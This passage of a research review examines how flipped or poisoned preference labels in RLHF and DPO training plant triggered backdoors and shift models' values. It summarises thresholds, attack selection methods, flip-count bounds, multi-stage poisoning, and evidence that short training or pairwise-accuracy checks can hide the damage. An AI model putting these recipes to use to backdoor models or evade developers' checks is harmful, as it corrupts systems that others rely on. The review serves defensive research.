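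| Fu and colleagues | 5% | Trigger | Partly | Policy (DPO) | Quality scores fall by 13 to 33 points on average |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 25% | None | Yes | Policy (DPO) | As much harm as 50% random flips |
| Gao and colleagues | 50% | None | No | Policy (DPO) | Slightly worse than before training |
| Wenbin Wu | 50% | None | No | Reward model | Accuracy falls to chance |

All the results at 5% or below involve a pattern, and all those at 25% or above lack one. The pattern therefore seems to matter most, but the studies also differ in their models, data and training, so comparisons within a single study are better evidence.

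### One dataset, from 0.5% to 50%

Pathmanathan and colleagues used DPO to train three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, the same data Rando and Tramèr used. In most experiments, they added a trigger to the prompts in some comparisons and reversed the labels, choosing the comparisons either at random or for their expected influence on training. They then used an uncorrupted reward model to score the trained models' answers to 200 test prompts.

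The table shows how far the trigger lowered that score after five passes through the data. Larger numbers mean more harmful answers.

| Model | Random, 0.5% | Random, 4% | Random, 5% | Influential, 0.5% | Influential, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.08 | 3.02 | 4.26 | 2.46 | 2.95 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 3.01 | 3.57 | 1.62 | 4.57 |
| Gemma | −0.12 | 5.25 | 6.27 | 2.49 | 5.00 |

At 0.5% of the data, or about 212 comparisons, influential errors clearly affected all three models, while random errors had almost no effect. According to the paper, 0.5% of influential errors can do as much harm as about 4% of random errors. That is roughly right for Llama 2, but on Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% did only about half as much harm as 4% of random errors. It is safer to treat 1% as the equivalent, since it matched the harm from 4% of random errors on Llama 2 and Gemma and exceeded it on Mistral. Choosing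 influential errors therefore cut the number needed to about a quarter, rather than the eighth implied by the paper's figures.

The low threshold also depends on long training. GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully). With 0.5% influential errors, the average rating was 2.09 after two passes over the data, close to the 1.99 for random errors at the same rate. After five passes, it was 3.42. A developer who stopped after two passes would have concluded that 0.5% was harmless.

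Weakening the KL penalty also made the damage worse, as the formula for the ideal policy predicts. A weaker penalty should worsen the damage from an honest rater's error in the same way.

The influential comparisons differed between models. Llama 2's barely overlapped with those of the other two models, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Honest raters are unlikely to make their mistakes on exactly the comparisons that matter most to one particular model. In this experiment, the 4 to 5% figure for random selection is therefore more relevant to sincere mistakes that share a recognisable feature. Less corruption can be enough, since Dutta and colleagues got strong effects when they corrupted 1% of the data and used an angry tone as the trigger.

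When the errors were random, DPO was no more fragile than PPO, and both needed roughly 4 to 5% corruption. DPO was more fragile only when the errors were influential. Rando and Tramèr had tried corrupting the comparisons with the largest reward gaps, but this didn't make the attack more effective under PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning a reward model before the policy makes this kind of selection less effective.

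Without a trigger, the thresholds were much higher. In a test on Mistral alone, reversing 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence, did as much harm as reversing 50% at random. In this experiment, random errors with a trigger did more harm than influential errors without one, probably because the model couldn't treat the corrupted comparisons as an exception when there was no trigger.

The 25% and 5% figures also refer to different kinds of damage. Influential errors at 25% roughly cancelled the safety lesson, as random flips do at 50%. With a trigger, 5% was enough to teach the model the opposite lesson for some prompts without changing the rest of its behaviour.

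### Moving one response

The 0.3% result is about a much smaller change. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public set of about 30,000 safety comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. They took the response that an uncorrupted model scored lowest and tried to raise its score. They measured success by the share of other responses that the target then matched or beat, which reached 100%. They were equally successful at lowering the score of the best response. In both cases, the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed.

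The task was harder because the target response started at the very bottom, but the structure of the dataset made it easier. Wu and colleagues explain that the comparisons cover a fairly small set of prompts and responses, and that many responses are identical or nearly so. A few dozen labels can therefore be most of the evidence about a given response, so the corruption rate among labels involving the target response was probably far above the overall 0.3%. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost, whereas they ran the others five times.

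The same team then trained policies with the corrupted reward models, this time for a target picked at random. Before corruption, the policy gave the target response less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of labels reversed, and to 99% with 5% reversed. The policy was nearly as easy to mislead as the reward model, whereas in Rando and Tramèr's experiment misleading the policy took about ten times as many wrong labels as misleading the reward model. The tasks are very different, though, because one response to one prompt is much less to learn than a general willingness to do harm.

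Outside language models, the thresholds were higher. In two of three simulated robot tasks, reversing 10% of the labels raised the worst movement past only slightly more than half of the others. In video games, reversing 5% raised the worst behavior past nearly 50% of the others. With product reviews, 1% was enough to raise the worst review past 60 to 70% of the others, and 5% raised it past all of them. With a simpler reward model for the reviews, it took 10%. The 0.3% figure is therefore the extreme case in a study whose other results run past 10%, and citing it as the amount of corruption that breaks a reward model overstates the finding.

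### The same dose in 22 models

Fu and colleagues kept the amount of corrupted data fixed and varied the model. For their benchmark, PoisonBench, they used DPO to train 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on two kinds of corrupted data.

In one test, researchers altered 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. They had a language model rewrite the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added an ordinary question to the end of the prompt as a trigger. They left the labels unchanged. They then measured how much more often the model mentioned the inserted term when the trigger was present, compared with a model trained on the original data.

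In the other test, they reversed the labels on 5% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback, using the same trigger. The new winner was always worse on one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. They selected these pairs rather than drawing them at random. They measured the effect as the fall in that quality, which a separate reward model scored on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

The same 3% share of poisoned data affected models very differently. Averaged over the four names, mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 in Qwen-1.5-14B. The name mattered as much as the model. In Llama-3-8B, mentions of Tesla rose by 6 percentage points and mentions of Trump by 86.

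Fu and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how often a model already mentions the name. That fits Llama-3-8B, whose uncorrupted version mentioned Trump in 36 of 8,552 test answers and Tesla in only 5. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2-7B mentioned Starbucks in 2 answers before corruption and in about 95% of answers afterwards.

The trigger also made a large difference. When Fu and colleagues changed only the trigger, keeping the same model (Llama-3-8B), name (Tesla) and dose, the rise ranged from 5 to 97 points. Triggers that fitted naturally into the conversation tended to have weaker effects. This is mildly reassuring about honest mistakes, because their distinguishing features are usually part of the conversation. However, Dutta and colleagues' results with an angry tone show that natural features can be effective triggers.

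By comparison, the training method mattered little. In a test with reversed labels on Llama-2-7B, DPO led to an average fall of 30 points, and four related methods to falls of 23 to 29. Longer training didn't always make models learn the errors. After five passes through the corrupted data, Yi-1.5-9B still mentioned Tesla and Trump in fewer than 10% of its answers. Nobody seems to know why this model was resistant.

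### Does the effect follow a law?

Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two names, and reported a "log-linear" relationship:

$$\ln f = a\,r + b$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that mention the name, $r$ is the share of corrupted comparisons, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and name. The logarithm applies to the effect ($f$), not the dose ($r$). *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* reverses this when it describes the effect as growing with the logarithm of the dose.

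The difference matters a great deal at low doses, because an effect that grows with the logarithm of the dose rises quickly and then levels off, while the effect in the fitted equation starts slowly and accelerates. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, $a$ is 143.37 and $b$ is −7.41, so each additional percentage point of corruption multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. The next table compares the fitted values with the rates that Fu and colleagues measured at 3% corruption in their main experiment.

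| Model and name | Fitted, 1% | Fitted, 3% | Measured, 3% | Fitted, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tesla | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, Trump | 4.9% | 189% | 86% | over 100% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Tesla | 0.3% | 6.5% | 65% | over 100% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Trump | 1.8% | 71% | 83% | over 100% |

For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, Fu and colleagues' equation gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no corruption and 0.25% at a dose of 1%, a change that few users would notice. Most of the effect comes between doses of 3% and 5%. These figures count against the conclusion they draw from the law, that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can substantially change a model's behaviour.

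The law describes the two Phi-2 cases well, and Llama-3-8B with Tesla fairly well. It fails for Qwen-1.5-14B with Tesla, where the measured rate is ten times the fitted one, even though the reported fit is nearly perfect ($R^2 = 0.97$). The fitted curve and the main experiment may come from separate training runs with very different results, or the fit may be based mostly on lower doses. In three of the six cases, the fitted curve also exceeds 100% by a dose of 5%, which is impossible for a share of answers, so a realistic curve would have to flatten near 100%.

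The data supports the claim that, over some range, a small increase in the dose can change the effect on a policy from almost none to very large. That alone could explain why two careful experiments with doses of 2% and 5% reach opposite conclusions. But the law can't predict where the steep part begins for a new model, and it isn't reliable for doses well below 1%.

The relationship between the amount of corruption and its effect also varies by measure. Rando and Tramèr's reward model changed most at the smallest poisoning rate, whereas randomly flipped labels did most of their harm as the flip rate approached 50%.

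### Larger models

Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed, and their test with names supports this. The results of the test with reversed labels are more consistent. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, with results averaged over the four names or the four qualities.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Rise in mentions (points) | Fall in quality (points) |
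|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 → 7 | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 → 9 | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 → 9 | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7 → 13 | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 → 14 | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 → 32 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |

When the labels were reversed, the larger model in each of the six families lost more quality. The larger models started with higher scores, so they had more to lose, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. For example, Llama-2-13B lost about 38% of its original score, while Llama-2-7B lost about 34%.

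This could still be consistent with Wenbin Wu's suggestion that larger reward models tolerate more noise, because a more capable model may be better both at finding the general rule despite scattered errors and at noticing an exception to it. The differences in the table are small, however.

### The fewest flips that could work

Theorists have approached the question from the other end and asked how few reversed labels could possibly move a model to a given target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* answers this for a simplified form of DPO, in which a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a label then changes the slope of the training loss by a fixed amount, no larger than $2\beta$, whatever the model has learned so far. The number of flips $K$ must therefore satisfy

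$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $g$ is the slope of the uncorrupted loss at the target policy. It measures how strongly the original comparisons would pull the model away from the target, and the flips have to cancel that pull. The bound is only a minimum. In some datasets no set of flips will do, and finding the smallest set that works is computationally hard in general.

The bound helps to settle whether the number of wrong labels matters or their share. The loss is summed over all the comparisons, so if the target policy behaves differently on every subject, every comparison counts against the change, and their combined effect grows in proportion to the dataset. Wrong labels must then make up a fixed share of the data. The same paper cites an earlier analysis with a similar result, in which the number of corrupted comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to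 the original dataset.

Now suppose the target differs from the normal policy only on debts to relatives, and the model has a separate feature for that subject. Comparisons about cooking count no more against the target than against the normal policy, so adding a million of them doesn't raise the bound. A fixed *number* of wrong labels can then be enough, which would explain why Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. In the example that opened this section, 251 reversed labels are 0.25% of 100,000 comparisons. If 900,000 comparisons about other subjects were added, the same 251 labels would be only 0.025% of the total.

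In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower limits on the fewest label flips an attacker needs, and find that a large dataset can even reduce the number. A reward model with a few thousand features can't capture every detail of a hundred thousand labels, so many different sets of flips lead to the same scores. The more the comparisons outnumber the features, the more likely it is that a smaller set of flips will have the same effect. In their simulations, the attack needed fewer flips once there were about five comparisons per feature.

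They tested this on the attack that Wang and colleagues had used to make a model's answers longer. They cut the number of reversals by 20 to 30% on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF and by 8 to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons. On a dataset with fewer than 4,000, there was no reduction. With fewer reversals, the attack on HH-RLHF still made answers longer, but by less than the original attack did, and for one of the three models by only half as much.

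This qualifies the idea that more data protects a model, but only for an attacker who can see the whole dataset and calculate which labels to reverse.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that when the features are fixed, a richer set of features never reduces the number of labels an attacker must reverse to reach the target. In PoisonBench, however, the same share of reversed labels did more damage to the larger models. Both results can be right, because training in PoisonBench also changed the features, and the benchmark measured damage rather than whether a model reached an exact target.

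### Errors in more than one stage

Nearly all of these experiments corrupt only one stage of training. But the example answers that a model usually learns to imitate first can also contain mistakes. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrupted both stages in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The example answers included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The researchers added a trigger to a small share of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. They then added the same trigger to some of the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and reversed their labels. Finally, they counted how often the finished model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The results below are for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with DPO.

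| Refusals corrupted | Comparisons corrupted | Harmful answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean comparisons removed the effect of the corrupted examples, but slightly corrupted comparisons did not. Sanderson and colleagues compare these cases by adding the two percentages, which is misleading because they refer to different totals. In the third row, 0.5% of the refusals is about 22 answers and 1% of the comparisons is about 425 pairs, or roughly 450 records in total. Corrupting 1.5% of the comparisons alone takes about 640. The advantage of spreading the errors across refusals and comparisons is therefore larger than it looks. The last row, which they describe as a larger budget with a smaller effect, involves only about 300 records.

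With PPO, corrupted examples alone had almost no effect on the final policy. Reversing 5% of the comparisons alone also had almost no effect, although Rando and Tramèr's policies had begun to give harmful answers at that rate. Using both produced a policy that often complied with harmful requests, except in the smallest model. This is good support for the idea that PPO can only strengthen what a policy already sometimes writes, because the policy learned to comply from the corrupted examples and the corrupted reward model then kept rewarding this.

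The order of the stages also mattered. When Sanderson and colleagues put a round of clean DPO between the corrupted examples and PPO, the behaviour mostly disappeared, and PPO with the corrupted reward model didn't bring it back. But behaviour the model learned from corrupted comparisons during DPO persisted into PPO.

The two stages also had to use the same trigger. When the triggers differed, the one from the example answers had only a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO. A single mistaken belief could plausibly meet this condition, because it could shape both the answers people write and the comparisons they judge. If raters who think relatives needn't be repaid also write some of the example answers, the thresholds from single-stage experiments may be too high for that case. Nobody seems to have tested this with a belief in place of a trigger.

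## Which values shift most easily

In PoisonBench, reversing 5% of the labels lowered models' helpfulness scores about eight times as much as their honesty scores. Fu and colleagues conclude that honesty and truthfulness are "more resilient". If so, raters' mistakes about honesty would matter less than their mistakes about what is useful. No other corruption study compares as many qualities across as many models, so it matters a lot whether the scores support that conclusion.

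### Four qualities at the same dose

The table shows how much the score for each targeted quality fell across the 22 models when the trigger was present. For the reversed UltraFeedback pairs, it also shows the gap between GPT-4's 1-to-5 ratings of the two answers on that quality, and how the new winner's length compared with the loser's.

| Quality | Average fall | Smallest to largest fall | Rating gap within pairs | Length of new winner |
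|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43 | 21–58 | 1.9 | 29% shorter |
| Instruction-following | 37 | 15–48 | 2.4 | 3% longer |
| Truthfulness | 12 | 2–20 | 2.3 | 33% longer |
| Honesty | 5 | 0–12 | 2.3 | 7% longer |

The ranking is too consistent across models to be chance. Honesty fell least and truthfulness second least in all 22 models, while helpfulness and instruction-following swapped ranks in only five. In a separate test on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, DPO training on corrupted labels lowered helpfulness by 37 points and harmlessness by 23. Helpfulness also fell more than harmlessness under the four related training methods.

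### Whether the falls are comparable

All these scores come from ArmoRM, an open reward model that scores several qualities separately. A reward model's units are arbitrary. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) audited 27 reward models, partly by changing a worker's pronoun in a sentence from male to female. The change moved ArmoRM's overall score by an average of 0.002 and the score of another model, Eurus-RM-7B, by 27. The gap arises because Eurus uses much larger numbers, not because it is thousands of times more biased. The scales of two scores within ArmoRM could differ in the same way. For example, an outright lie might lower the honesty score by 15 points while a useless answer lowers the helpfulness score by 50.

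Differences in scale probably don't explain the result, judging by the uncorrupted models' scores. Their honesty scores ran from 42 for OLMo-1B to 73 for Qwen-2.5-14B, and their helpfulness scores from 41 to 65 for the same two models, so the honesty scale is not compressed in general. Corruption lowered helpfulness by about 1.8 times the helpfulness gap between those two models, and honesty by about a sixth of the honesty gap. This check is imperfect because OLMo-1B is less capable than Qwen-2.5-14B rather than more deceitful.

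The HH-RLHF comparison is harder to defend. Its helpfulness score predicts a quality rating, while its harmlessness score predicts whether an answer is safe. Bad training can make an answer about boiling an egg useless, but it is unlikely to make it dangerous. On a test set with many such prompts, harmlessness would fall less than helpfulness even if the model had learned equally well from both kinds of bad feedback.

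Starting scores could also affect the comparison, because a score that starts near the bottom can't fall far. Honesty started a little above 63 on average and helpfulness at about 58, so honesty had more room to fall. It is less clear how low each score can go in practice. Llama-3.1-8B's helpfulness fell from 64 to about 6, so real answers can score near zero for helpfulness. No model's honesty fell nearly as low, so the results don't show what score ArmoRM would give a thoroughly dishonest answer.

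Small models may also have had little honesty to lose, because many of their false statements come from ignorance. Honesty fell by an average of about 2 points in the eight models with up to 4 billion parameters and about 8 points in the four with 13 billion or more. The fall in honesty was therefore more than three times as large in the larger models, while the fall in helpfulness was only about a third larger. Honesty still changed less than the other values in the larger models, but by a smaller margin.

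The four qualities also overlap. An answer that ignores the question is unhelpful and fails to follow instructions, so the top two rows of the table may largely reflect the same damage. The bottom two overlap as well, since a model's honesty and truthfulness scores were typically within a point of each other before corruption. There may therefore be only two separate findings, one about usefulness and one about accuracy.

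Some qualities seem to be able to change separately from others. *SAFER* reports that reversing a small share of labels in safety data lowered a reward model's safety score with little change in its score for ordinary chat. But those reward models were trained on safety-oriented comparisons, so the reversed labels may have contained little information about chat.

The average gap in GPT-4's ratings was larger for honesty than for helpfulness, which counts against another possible objection, that the reversed pairs barely differed in honesty. It is less clear what the ratings meant. In an example that Fu and colleagues print, a user asks for a summary of a hypothetical book. An answer that invents a plot, as the user wanted, has an honesty rating of 1, while one that objects that no such book exists has a rating of 5. In their example for truthfulness, the user asks for an *implausible* answer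 to how often a man was born. "A thousand times a day" has a rating of 1 and "once" has a rating of 5.

Reversing such labels would teach a model to make things up when a user asks it to, which is different from lying to someone who wants the truth. Two examples are too few to show how common such labels were among the roughly 3,100 reversed pairs for each quality. If they were common, the small fall in honesty may mean only that the corrupted labels taught something other than dishonesty.

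The helpfulness labels also favored much shorter answers, so a model could have learned to be brief rather than unhelpful, and its score would have fallen just as much. Length can't be the main explanation, however, because the instruction-following score fell by 37 points even though the answers in those pairs hardly differed in length.

A fair comparison would use pairs of answers that human judges consider equally far apart on the chosen quality and similar in everything else, including length. Each quality would also need the same number of sound comparisons teaching it. The test prompts would need to give the model a real opportunity to fail, which for honesty means questions like the one about the brother's loan, where a false answer would be more welcome than a true one. The uncorrupted model should fail equally often on each quality, and independent judges should count clear failures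 instead of relying on one reward model's points. PoisonBench kept the corruption rate, the trigger and the training method the same, which is useful but not enough to rank values.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Even in a fair comparison, some values might shift more than others, possibly because a model shifts most where its answers were evenly split before training. Shapira and colleagues proved a result about sycophancy that includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the behaviour occurred before training. This factor applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, and it is largest when $p$ is one half.

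If wrong labels give a behaviour a reward advantage equal to $\beta$, they multiply its odds by 2.7.

| Before training | After training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

A model that deceives users in 1% of its answers would look very resistant here, although the labels changed its scores exactly as much as in the other rows. If this explanation is right, the resistance will disappear when researchers measure changes in odds instead of percentage points. It would also be temporary, since three more changes of the same size would raise the deception rate from 2.7% to about 36%.

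Values may also shift more easily when the two answers in a pair clearly differ on them. Suppose both replies about the loan say that the user should tell his brother, but one is friendlier. A reward model would learn little about honesty from that pair, whichever reply was labeled better. If so, a small set of sharply contrasting pairs could change a value that many more wrong labels on other pairs might leave unchanged.

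Pretraining might also make some values harder to change. It uses far more text than any preference dataset contains, and may leave leanings that a few thousand labels can't undo. If so, the same preference data should produce different values in different base models, and labels should have more effect when they agree with what a model already favours.

### The same dose with four names

In PoisonBench's other test, models learned to mention a name. Fu and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared when the data was uncorrupted, so the test can be used to check the idea about undecided models.

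| Name | Mentions without corruption, per 8,552 answers | Average rise after corruption (points) | Models in which it rose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | about 5 | 16 | 2 |
| Starbucks | about 1 | 34 | 6 |
| Trump | about 29 | 31 | 7 |
| Immigration | about 11 | 35 | 7 |

The rates for the two political terms rose by 33 points on average and those for the two brands by 25, but this gap is entirely due to Tesla, and Starbucks rose more than Trump. The starting rates don't predict the order either. If the labels had multiplied every name's odds by the same amount, Trump would have risen most and Starbucks least.

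Tesla's apparent resistance depended on the trigger and the training stage, so it doesn't show that the name is hard to teach. When Fu and colleagues put the corrupted answers into the imitation stage, mentions of Tesla in Llama-3-8B rose by 95 points instead of 6, and mentions of the other three names rose by 89 to 99 points. Changing only the trigger had a similarly large effect on Tesla. Honesty's apparent resistance could also depend on these conditions.

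The test is also a poor measure of political values, because an answer can mention a subject without taking a side. When Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump after corruption, a sentiment classifier labeled 36% of those answers positive, 48% neutral and 17% negative.

### How opinions change during training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) is the best source of evidence about opinions themselves. The researchers followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages of training. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the subject, opposed it or was neutral. They treated the average probability of each stance as the model's value on that subject. They also checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92%.

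Most of the change in values came while the models were learning to imitate example answers. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model that often declined to take sides. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 in Llama-3-3B, and nearly all of that increase came in the first tenth of training. When trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the same model instead became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold views on immigration.

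Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is fair for most of their results but not all. On UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.01 under DPO, but by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model.

The researchers suspected that the two answers in a typical pair differ more in style than in values, and they found only minor differences in stance between most winning and losing answers. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The supporting answer always won in one version of the data and always lost in the other.

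With these pairs, DPO moved Llama-3-3B strongly towards supporting immigration, by 0.53. Training it to oppose immigration moved it towards opposition, but not enough to make that its main stance. SimPO moved it by 0.15 towards support. PPO hardly moved it in either direction, with changes of 0.00 and −0.02, although a weaker KL penalty allowed more movement.

The algorithms and models were the same as before, so this is good evidence that the contrast within pairs matters. It also means values can look stable in ordinary preference training simply because the data rarely tests them. The difference between the two directions fits the idea that models move less towards something they rarely do. It fits equally well with the idea that earlier training makes models resist the change, since that training is what made opposition rare.

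These experiments didn't vary the share of wrong labels, and on a contested subject such as immigration there is no agreed wrong side. But someone who thinks the labels favored the mistaken side would count every label on that subject as wrong, a local corruption rate of 100%. Under DPO, fewer than ten thousand such comparisons changed the model's opinion substantially.

### What reward models inherit

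Because developers build reward models from language models, a reward model may already favour some values before it is trained on any rater's feedback. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

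One study compared how reward models rank words about agency, meaning individual goals and abilities, and words about communion, meaning relationships with others. Models built on Llama ranked agency words such as "success" higher than models built on Gemma did, and the reverse held for communion words such as "friends". On average, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Earlier work by some of the same researchers examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma ranked "Love" first, and the one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" first.

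Llama-based and Gemma-based models also ranked moral words differently. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference on care clearly reversed when the question asked for the *worst* thing. For loyalty, sanctity and authority, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was positive or negative. That looks more like a general tendency to rank certain words highly than a moral preference, so the results on care are more convincing than those on loyalty.

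Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models before preference training. They then trained their own reward models from the two starting points on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. With another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

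This supports the idea that values from pretraining persist, but it doesn't show that they would resist labels aimed at them. Annotators of ordinary preference data seldom have to choose between love and freedom. Bhatia and colleagues needed a tenth as many comparisons to shift a stance when the pairs addressed it directly, though they measured policies rather than reward models, and a different kind of value. The slow change in ordinary training may therefore depend more on what the comparisons are about than on how resistant the model's values are to change. Training both base models on the same labels, aimed directly at care or fairness, would help separate these two explanations.

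One-word answers are also a narrow test, because a reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" might give the same scores to two replies about the brother's loan.

### Political and social leanings

Political leanings in reward models vary widely by subject. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used a language model to help write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, then scored them with three public reward models. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. When the overall lean is combined with each subject's own effect, left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points higher on animal rights and climate change and about 0.35 higher on immigration, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 higher on taxation.

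A single figure for political bias would hide this variation. Raters also don't account for all of the bias. When Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, 11 of 12 still leaned left, even after the researchers had removed openly political examples. Quirks of style probably explain the lean for one of the four datasets, but not for the others. The models may have linked political views with truth during pretraining. Whatever the cause, training the models to prefer truth also shifted their political lean, though the labels had little to do with politics.

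Political scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the labels. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning and prompt wording both affected models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that the political content of the fine-tuning data made no systematic difference. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left by default. When given cues about who was asking, they shifted about eight times as far to the right as to the left. Part of a model's apparent politics may therefore depend on the audience it infers, and a corruption study that measured only default answers could mistake a change in that inference for a change in values.

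Different kinds of social bias also move separately. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models pairs of sentences in which one continued a short context with a stereotype and the other went against it. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, preferred the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender, 58% about professions, 43% about race and 40% about religion. Across all pairs, it preferred the stereotype about half the time, which would usually be taken as a sign of neutrality. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred its opposite.

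Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduces racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. This is plausible, because raters may notice a religious slur more readily than an assumption that a nurse is a woman. However, their audit compares finished models, so it can't show which stage of training made the difference. The base-model family was a better predictor of how well a model avoided racial and religious stereotypes than its rank on a standard benchmark, which suggests that pretraining plays a role.

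ArmoRM's results on fairness depend heavily on the test used. It treated male and female pronouns almost identically, yet it preferred the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of the sentence pairs, the strongest such preference among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined most closely. In a test of safety judgements, it picked the better answer 76% of the time on discrimination and over 90% of the time in its best category. A study that corrupted fairness labels and used ArmoRM to measure the result could easily underestimate the damage.

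### Moral values that still need a test

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have corrupted a known share of preference comparisons about fairness, cruelty, loyalty and the moral standing of animals, then measured the effect on each separately. Several studies address something close to one of these values. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* covers dialect bias, which is one aspect of fairness. Hahm and colleagues amplified nine biases, including sexism, but did so without wrong labels.

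The experiments on harmlessness measured cruelty only as part of a broader category. Helping a burglar and mocking a grieving user are both harmful, but only the mockery is cruel, so a fall in harmlessness could come entirely from answers that aren't cruel. Loyalty seems to have been tested only through rankings of single words. For animals, Fulay and colleagues measured which way three reward models leaned, but not how easily wrong labels would change that.

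*Histoires Morales* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing everyday morality. Leteno and colleagues translated 12,000 short stories into French, each with a social norm, a situation and two possible actions. In one, a man out with friends sees that his parents are calling. He either answers and promises to call back, or ignores them and goes to a bar. Other stories are about tipping, honesty between partners and responsibilities towards animals. Leteno and colleagues used DPO to train models to favour either the moral or the immoral actions, and found they could easily influence the models in both directions.

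That result should worry anyone who expects basic decency to be hard to train out of a model. But the training pushed models towards immoral actions in general, so it doesn't show whether they abandon a duty to a parent more easily than a duty to an animal. Each story states the norm at stake, so researchers could test this by sorting the stories by norm, reversing the same share of labels in each group, and comparing the changes in odds.

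Researchers testing which values shift most easily would need to word their questions in several ways. On the English version of a set of stories, the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely preferred the action that followed the norm in 88 to 95% of pairs. On another set of judgements, about everyday right and wrong, one of those models chose correctly 39% of the time with one prompt and 99.6% with a more explicit one. A change of wording can shift a moral score more than most of the corruption in PoisonBench did.

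## Can corrupted feedback be noticed and repaired?

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which labels they had changed and tested for the effect they expected. A developer with ordinary rater data doesn't know which labels are wrong or what effect to test for. The usual check is to measure pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, which misses most of the damage.

### Why the usual check shows so little

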